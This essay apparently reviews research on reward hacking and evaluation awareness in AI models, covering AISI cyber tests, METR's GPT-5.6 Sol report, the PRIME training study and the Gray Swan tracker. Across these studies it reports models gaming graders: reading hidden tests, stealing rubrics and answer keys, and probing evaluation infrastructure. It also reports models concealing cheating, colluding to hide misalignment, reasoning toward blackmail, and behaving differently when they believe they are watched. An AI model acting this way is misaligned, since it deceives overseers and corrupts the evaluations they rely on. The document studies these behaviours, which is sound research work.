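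Another study of Anthropic models suggests that believing a grader is present can matter even when the request stays the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The model cheated on benchmarks but still refused to help ordinary users with a terrorist plot. Anthropic could get it to comply by adding a statement that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible in its environment. The result shows what such training can produce, not how a released Claude behaves, because Qi and colleagues built this model to be unusually prone to hacking.

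### When a model guesses the wrong test

In these experiments, researchers chose what the model would believe or suppressed what it already represented. In ordinary evaluations, models guess what a test rewards, and they are often wrong.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models behaved in a safety evaluation and in similar situations in real use. The evaluation gave the models long tasks in which they encountered warnings, restrictions or obstacles. According to Infobae, an Argentine news site, the evaluation tested whether models respect warnings, and the real cases came from anonymised Codex logs.

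All six models did worse in the evaluation than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. This is the opposite of the usual worry that models behave well only while being tested. The models did notice the difference, since they mentioned being evaluated far more often in the evaluation.

The models' beliefs about the purpose of the evaluation seem to have mattered more. Models succeeded in 46.1 per cent of all attempts. The rate was 61.3 per cent when they correctly inferred that the evaluation was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent when they guessed that it was about resisting prompt injection. A prompt injection is a malicious instruction hidden in material that a model reads, such as a web page or a tool's output, and a well-behaved model should ignore it. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for a prompt injection will therefore ignore the warning, and may do so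 because it is trying to pass.

These success rates do not by themselves show that the guess caused the behaviour, because some warnings may have been clearer than others, and so easier both to identify and to respect. Hsu and Arnesen therefore changed what the models were told. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated had no significant effect. Naming the correct aim or an incorrect one moved the success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

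This intervention shows that the stated aim affects behaviour, but it is weaker evidence of reward-seeking than the contrastive method. A model that learns that a test is about respecting warnings may take this as a hint that warnings matter here, and respect them without wanting a high score. To distinguish this from reward-seeking, a researcher would have to make the test's aim conflict with what the user or developer wants, as Højmark and colleagues did.

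The comparison with real use is also limited, because Hsu and Arnesen describe the match between test cases and real cases as approximate, and six models are a small sample. Differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. But the gap was largest in the models that most often stated an incorrect aim, as one would expect if wrong guesses caused much of it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better scores in the evaluation still tended to do better in real use. The evaluation could therefore help a developer choose between two models, although its scores understated how often each one respected warnings in practice.

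Earlier work found the opposite effect. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing models' awareness of being evaluated increased covert harmful behaviour, and that adding it reduced such behaviour. The two results are compatible if the models in the earlier tests correctly guessed that somebody was checking their honesty. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers reached a similar view after studying Gemini in artificial scenarios, concluding that "it depends on what the model thinks the environment is for" (quoted in Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*). When Gemini thought a scenario was a puzzle or a test of its abilities, it took more unethical actions, and in one case it reasoned that the solution was blackmail.

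*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which the effect differed between two later Anthropic models. The models were tested in a honeypot, an environment built to tempt a model into taking an illegitimate shortcut. Adding one line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 per cent, but Claude Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment covered a single environment and took a couple of days, and the post describes the results as very tentative. The added line also stated what the test measured, which may be why it reduced cheating in Fable 5.2 when Hsu and Arnesen's plain announcement of a test had no significant effect on their models.

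Here the belief about the grader made the model cheat less. The model took the shortcut in a third of runs without the added line, so it evidently knew of it. How often it cheated depended on what it thought the environment measured, so a model that rarely cheats in a recognisable test of behaviour may cheat more on a task that looks like a test of ability. Fable 5.2 did cheat on an ordinary benchmark task with exploitable flaws.

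### What false beliefs do to a directed search

A search is directed only if it uses information about where the grader errs, and a false belief doesn't provide any. The late o3 checkpoint wrote single quotes for a grader that existed only in invented documents. It acted on this belief just as it would have on a true one, but it gained nothing from the quotes.

The contrastive gap therefore measures how strongly a model acts on its beliefs, and says nothing about how often they are true. A simple calculation combines the two. Suppose a developer is equally likely to use either of two graders. One rewards finished tasks at all costs, so it overrates answers that break a promise, and the other rewards honesty. The model's belief about which grader it faces is correct with probability q, whichever grader that is. Let a be the rate at which it breaks promises when it believes that the grader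 rewards completion, and b the rate when it believes that the grader rewards honesty. The model then breaks promises more often under the first grader than under the second by

(2q − 1)(a − b).

The table uses the late checkpoint's rates of 87 and 9 per cent. Its last column gives the information usage, which here is the mutual information between the grader and the model's choice.

| Probability that the belief is correct | Difference in promise-breaking between the two graders | Information usage (nats) |
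|---|---|---|
| 100% | 78 points | 0.35 |
| 90% | 62 points | 0.21 |
| 75% | 39 points | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0 points | 0 |

In the last row, the model acts on its beliefs as strongly as in the first, but its choices are unrelated to its actual grader. If the belief is wrong more often than right, the difference becomes negative, and the model breaks its promises mostly when doing so lowers its score. Something similar may have happened when models mistook Hsu and Arnesen's warnings for prompt injections.

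A confident false belief can even make a model slightly less likely to hit a blind spot. In the earlier example, the ordinary policy hits the blind spot once in a billion answers. A model that wrongly places the blind spot somewhere else, and aims a tenth of its answers there, hits the real one only 0.9 times in a billion. If the wrong place was equally rare under the ordinary policy, the model's KL divergence from that policy is 1.75 nats, the same as for a model that aims a tenth of its answers at the real blind spot, so a developer who tracked only KL divergence could not tell the two models apart.

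The bounded-search objection assumes that a model doesn't know its grader's errors. This assumption therefore holds when the model's beliefs are unrelated to those errors. That protects the grader, but the model can still behave badly. Ignoring a genuine warning is harmful, and the grader is right to give it a low score. But that score shouldn't be treated as a measure of how the same model behaves in real use, where it may never suspect a prompt injection.

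Feedback can change this because training rewards reinforce the guesses that happen to be right, whereas in a single evaluation a model usually gets no score in time to correct its guess. Suppose a model suspects ten possible flaws in its grader, of which one is real, and tries one of the ten at random in a tenth of its answers. Nine in ten of these attempts fail, but 1 per cent of all answers still hit the real flaw. With 256 responses per training step, that gives about 2.6 rewarded exploits per step if the grader always accepts the exploit, which is above the lowest exposure that led to exploitation in Lyu and colleagues' main runs.

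A model that is certain its grader has a flaw it doesn't have would never try the real flaw, and so would never be rewarded for exploiting it. A model with several uncertain guesses is therefore more likely to learn an exploit during training, even though most of its guesses are false.

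## How often models find and use real weaknesses in their tests

A model's guess about its grader matters most when the grader has the flaw the model suspects. In the belief experiments, researchers supplied the beliefs, many of which were false. The tests used to evaluate finished models, however, often contain real weaknesses that nobody planted.

A model can benefit from a weakness in a test without looking for one. Suppose a test asks for an obscure fact, and a research paper about the test prints the answer. One model may stumble on the paper while searching the web for key phrases from the question. Another may work out which test it is taking and look for the answer key. Both get full marks, and both scores overstate the model's ability. But only the second model deliberately looked for a weakness, so only its success counts against the assumption that models search blindly.

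### Forbidden shortcuts in cyber tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body in the UK government, tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Each task hides a "flag", a string of letters and numbers, in a simulated computer environment. The model has to find it by hacking, but only within a stated scope. Checking the flag alone can't show whether the model stayed within that scope.

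In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined how often models broke these rules. It defines cheating as an action that is out of scope or explicitly forbidden and serves as a shortcut to the goal, whether or not the model means to deceive anyone. A language-model monitor read the reasoning and actions in each run. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cases of cheating that people had identified. The monitor may still miss some cases, so AISI treats the results as lower bounds.

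All five models in the analysis tried to cheat, although no prompt told them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that each model had 475 runs. The intervals in the table are calculated from those numbers and assume that the runs are independent. Repeated runs of the same task probably aren't, which would make the real uncertainty larger.

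| Model | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) | 11–17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 10–16% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 9–15% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 7–12% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 6–11% |

AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and its rate of cheating. Most differences between neighbouring rows could be due to chance, but the one between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably isn't.

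The table shows how often models try a forbidden shortcut, not how often they get an inflated score from it. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated them.

In some of these attempts, models clearly targeted the test by probing the evaluation software to see if it would leak the solution. This makes little sense unless a model represents that software. Models also commonly searched the internet for solutions and attacked systems outside the task's scope, but they might do that on any difficult hacking job without thinking about a grader.

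The most striking attempt came in a task that AISI had misconfigured, leaving no honest solution. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, and set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage and leaked no information. A policy with no knowledge of how evaluations work would be very unlikely to produce such an attempt by chance.

A model's reasoning text often doesn't show whether it cheated deliberately. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40 per cent of its cheating cases, so Sol cheated and gave some sign of it in about 7.6 per cent of all its runs. Claude Opus 4.7, which adjusts how much it reasons before each action, left no reasoning in 87 per cent of its cheating cases, so it cheated and gave some sign of it in at most 1.2 per cent of all its runs. The gap probably has more to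 do with how much reasoning each model writes than with how deliberately it cheats.

In some runs, a model considered whether an action would count as cheating and then took it. When AISI asked models about their conduct afterwards, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half of the time. They often said it was permitted, and AISI thinks some may have misunderstood the rules. Their search could still have been directed, because a model can target the evaluation software while believing that it is allowed to.

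Misunderstanding what users want can't explain every case of reward hacking. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found that models exploited bugs in its scoring code even though they showed awareness that users didn't want this, and disavowed cheating when asked. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces a table from METR's post comparing prompt wordings. The rate of reward hacking was 80 per cent with the original prompt, 80 per cent when the prompt asked the model not to cheat, and 95 per cent when it asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended. These round percentages may come from few runs, so the rise to 95 may be due to chance, but the instructions evidently did not stop the hacking.

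### When the treatment of cheating decides the score

In June 2026, cheating left one of the best-known measures of AI capability without a usable result. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half of the time. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate then depended on what METR did with those attempts:

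- Counting them as failures, which is METR's standard method, gives 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which the tasks give reliable measurements.

Counting the attempts as successes takes the proxy score at face value. Counting them as failures treats every task on which Sol cheated as one it could not have solved, which may be too harsh. Discarding them removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It concluded that Sol's abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI. OpenAI had the right to review and approve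 the post, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

Sol's cheating included two clear examples of directed search, in which the model first obtained information about the grader that it could then use in its answer. On one task, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

The bounded-search objection doesn't account for models that can read the hidden tests. Suppose the date function has twenty hidden tests, drawn from ten million possible pairs of dates. A lookup table of twenty guessed pairs has about a 1 in 25,000 chance of covering even one test. But a model that uses its first submission to read the tests can cover all twenty with its second, so even a two-submission limit wouldn't stop it. Hidden tests help against informed models only as long as the models can't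 read them.

### A model that identified its test

Claude Opus 4.6 was tested on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. According to Rogero's summary of a March 2026 Anthropic post, the model sometimes worked out from a question which benchmark it came from, then looked for the answers online. Anthropic documented eighteen attempts in independent runs to recover the answer key, of which two succeeded.

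All eighteen attempts were directed, because the model acted on a correct belief about its test. Only two produced the answers; in the other sixteen, the model knew what to look for but failed to get it. Limiting what a model can access therefore still gives a test some protection, even when limiting the number of attempts does not.

Anthropic's revised system card for Opus 4.6 reports that an improved detection method flagged 11 unintended solutions in a configuration where several copies of the model worked together. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and the model still answered 8 of the 11 correctly. The benchmark score fell only from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent. Some of the flagged solutions may have been answers the model found by accident. The 8 correct reruns also suggest that METR's standard method can be too harsh, since a model that takes a shortcut may be able to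 solve the problem without it.

An interest in graders can also lead to much more serious behaviour than looking up answers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks. METR investigated and reported that the agents seemed motivated mainly by understanding how their evaluation's scorer worked, not by stealing answer keys.

A high rate of exploitation doesn't always mean that a model is targeting the grader. Rogero cites a June 2026 report by Cursor, which makes a coding tool, on 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on real software problems. An auditing model judged that in 63 per cent of the successful runs, Opus 4.8 had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Programmers often look up existing fixes, so a model might do this without treating the problem as a test. There is much stronger evidence that Opus 4.6 was targeting the grader.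 METR found that it tried to hack in about 80 per cent of its attempts at tasks in an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode, using elaborate methods to steal the grading rubric from the testing software.

These figures don't estimate how often models cheat in general. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, makes the same point about earlier cases from METR, which it treats as examples under particular tasks and agent software. METR thinks the wording of task instructions can influence how much cheating it observes.

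### From stumbling to aiming during training

A finished model offers little evidence of how it came to aim at its grader, so Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) followed models through reinforcement learning in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They use the acronym PRIME for a model's learned understanding of its grader, and divide it into three abilities: judging whether a solution solves the task, predicting whether the grader will accept it, and explaining how a solution could pass without solving the task.

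Their most detailed results concern Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open coding model, which they trained on competition programming problems. During training, they graded its answers with an incomplete set of tests that had three known loopholes. They measured how correct the answers really were with a complete set, which they did not use for training in the main runs. The model saw only the problem statements, so during training it could learn about the grader only from its scores. They counted an answer as a hack if it scored at least 80 per cent on the incomplete tests and less than 10 per cent on the complete ones.

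Beigi and colleagues measured the three abilities in three ways. Two other language models rated the model's written reasoning as it solved problems. The researchers also showed each checkpoint a fixed set of solutions, without their scores, and asked whether each one was correct, whether the grader would accept it, and why. Finally, they recorded the model's activations just before it answered those questions and looked for directions that corresponded to each ability. Because every checkpoint saw the same solutions, any change in the answers or activations had to come from the model.

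| Ability | Training step at which it appeared in the activations | Training step at which it appeared in answers to direct questions |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a solution is correct | 22 | 27 |
| Predicting what the grader accepts | 43 | 47 |
| Explaining an exploit | 96 | 103 |

Sustained hacking began only around step 164. Late in training, about 65 per cent of the model's answers were hacks. Its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49 per cent near step 100 and then fell to 12 per cent.

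"Sustained" here means that hacks made up at least 25 per cent of answers in two evaluations in a row, so isolated hacks could occur much earlier. In one example, the model submitted a hack at step 40, apparently believing it had solved the problem. At step 140 it submitted the same kind of hack, but noted that the tests would accept it even though it did not solve the problem. Across a fixed set of hacks, the share in which the model's reasoning was rated as treating the hack as a correct solution fell from 82 per cent at step 40 to 14 per cent at step 200, while the share in which it was rated as acknowledging that the hack was wrong rose from 11 to 74 per cent.

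The model seems to have found the exploit by chance at first and sought it deliberately later. The same output can therefore come from blind search at one stage of training and directed search at another. About a third of the exploit explanations the model gave when asked directly were missing from its written reasoning, so that reasoning would not have shown all of this.

A model's grasp of its grader also predicted later hacking. Beigi and colleagues sorted 200 checkpoints from before sustained hacking began by their current hack rate and by how often the model showed all three abilities at once. Among checkpoints with a current hack rate below 5 per cent, those with a weak grasp of the grader hacked in 5 per cent of answers twenty steps later, while those with a strong grasp hacked in 37 per cent. A developer could not have told these checkpoints apart by their current behaviour alone.

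### Whether the grasp of the grader causes the hacking

The order of events does not show that understanding caused the hacking. Both might increase just because training continues. The hacking could also have led to the understanding, because the early hacks earned rewards that could have taught the model what its grader accepts. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the number of rewarded exploits predicted which one would become established, without any measure of understanding.

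An intervention gives stronger evidence that the trained model uses its representation of the grader when it hacks. When Beigi and colleagues removed the directions for all three abilities from the model's activations, its hack rate fell by 26 percentage points. Removing random directions had a smaller effect. The model's accuracy on coding problems without a grader fell only from 61 to 59 per cent, so the intervention had not simply damaged its ability to program.

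The intervention also led the model to produce fewer partial solutions that passed the incomplete tests and more answers that failed outright. Beigi and colleagues conclude that these representations affect how the model responds to its grader in general, not only whether it hacks. The experiment does not show that the model needed them to become a frequent hacker. To test that, researchers would have to suppress the representations throughout training and see whether hacking still developed.

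Beigi and colleagues also changed the grader during training without telling the model. At step 180 they made several copies of the model and continued training each with a different grader. When they closed two of the three loopholes, between 85 and 91 per cent of hacks used the one that remained. The copies got better at explaining the remaining exploit 12 to 17 steps before they began using it more. But the switch to the remaining loophole is weak evidence of understanding, because reinforcement learning would favour whichever exploit still earned rewards even in a model that understood nothing.

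Another copy continued training with the complete tests as its grader. Its hack rate fell from 40 to 3 per cent, but it could still explain the exploits almost as often as before, which shows that a model can keep nearly all of its knowledge of how to hack while rarely hacking. When Beigi and colleagues brought back the flawed grader after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run. The model's understanding may have sped up the return, but so may the 3 per cent of answers that were still hacks, which gave training something to reinforce at once.

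These findings all come from coding tasks with a few known loopholes. The researchers caution that PRIME may take a different form elsewhere, and they do not claim it is the only mechanism behind hacking.

### Training and capability

Some later models hack very rarely. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models on 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, gives these rates of reward hacking over 25 scenarios:

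| Model | Developer | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places. With 25 scenarios and a single pass-or-fail run of each, the lowest possible rate above zero would be 4 per cent, so Gray Swan must have run the scenarios repeatedly or averaged partial scores. Even so, 25 scenarios can cover only a few of the ways a grader can fail.

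The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Greater capability probably doesn't explain the gap, since GPT-6.2 Astra, a flagship model, has the lowest rate. The rates group by developer, which suggests that differences in training matter a great deal. AISI also concluded from its cyber tests that training techniques, including alignment training, substantially shape how often a model cheats.

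Models from a single developer allow a closer comparison. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* tested models on artificial tasks where reward hacking required them to cause serious harm and evade oversight. Claude Sonnet 4.0 hacked in more than half of the tasks, while the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 each hacked in fewer than 10 per cent. The hacking rate rose and then fell, although capability presumably increased with each release.

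A model with a low rate of reward hacking may still be unsafe in other respects, and the developer of a model with a high rate may also make safer ones. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that results on the tracker depend heavily on the type of test. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, two other Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, had the best results on prompt injection, with attackers succeeding 2.3 and 2.5 per cent of the time.

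Capability can still affect hacking in ways that a ranking doesn't show. A model that can solve a problem honestly has less need for a loophole, so a strong model may hack rarely on easy scenarios and more often on hard ones. Rogero reports that on Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark, models that did not hack on standard tasks sometimes hacked on harder variants. Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's faster, cheaper models, may have faced more problems that it couldn't solve.

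Other comparisons disagree about whether more capable models hack more. Rogero notes that Cursor found more hacking in more capable models, except for GPT models. ImpossibleBench, which tests whether models exploit test cases, found the same pattern except for Claude models, while SpecBench, which uses long coding tasks, found less hacking in more capable models. These results make more sense if the rate of hacking depends on training as well as capability, with capability determining which exploits a model can find and training determining how often it uses them. NIST, the US standards agency, likewise warns evaluators that models are getting better at solving problems and may have had chances to learn reward hacking in training.

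### Low rates and recognised tests

A model might also score well on a test of reward hacking because it recognises the test. Suppose a model cheats in 40 per cent of the tasks it takes for ordinary work, but never when it suspects its honesty is being tested. If it recognises nine out of ten test scenarios, its measured rate will be 4 per cent, the same as for a model that cheats in 4 per cent of all tasks.

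Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models with a rate of 4.1 per cent, cheated much less in peralice's small experiment when told that the environment was a benchmark of behaviour. This is some reason to suspect that its 4.1 per cent rate depends partly on recognising that it is being tested, though the experiment can't show how much. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* also mentions awareness of being evaluated as a possible influence on its results.

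In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said the model's cheating was somewhat reassuring in one respect, because it was overt enough for OpenAI and METR to detect. If a future model showed far fewer faults, METR would worry that it had learned to evade detection. METR had seen Sol reason about its evaluation environment, and OpenAI had told METR that Sol had tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment.

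OpenAI's models have since gone from the highest rate of cheating in METR's tests to the lowest rate of hacking in Gray Swan's. This could mean that its later models learned to hide or suppress their cheating during tests, or that OpenAI fixed the problem in training. The two tests also differ in their tasks and methods, so the size of the change is uncertain.

Recognising a test can also raise cheating rates, as it did when Gemini took artificial scenarios for puzzles. Hunting for flags is a popular kind of hacking contest, and a model that recognises the format may assume that tricks are allowed. That would fit with the models that told AISI their shortcuts were allowed. The high rates for Grok and Gemini might therefore overstate how often these models would cheat in ordinary work, but the published figures don't confirm this.

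Evidence from real use helps, but it rarely covers the same behaviour. Rogero describes a study in which the research organisation Transluce searched real coding sessions for false claims of success and attempts to weaken monitoring or review. Transluce found high rates of both, and nearly 2 per cent of the transcripts in one collection contained flagrant or highly consequential cases. Models therefore misbehave outside tests too, but the study does not show how often GPT-6.2 Astra or any other model on Gray Swan's list would exploit a flawed grader in real use.

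A more direct check would be to give one model the same tasks with the same loopholes and vary only how much they look like a test. Researchers could also suppress the model's representation of being tested, as Anthropic did with a model's representation of a grader. If GPT-6.2 Astra's rate stayed near 0.8 per cent in both cases, test recognition would be an unlikely explanation.
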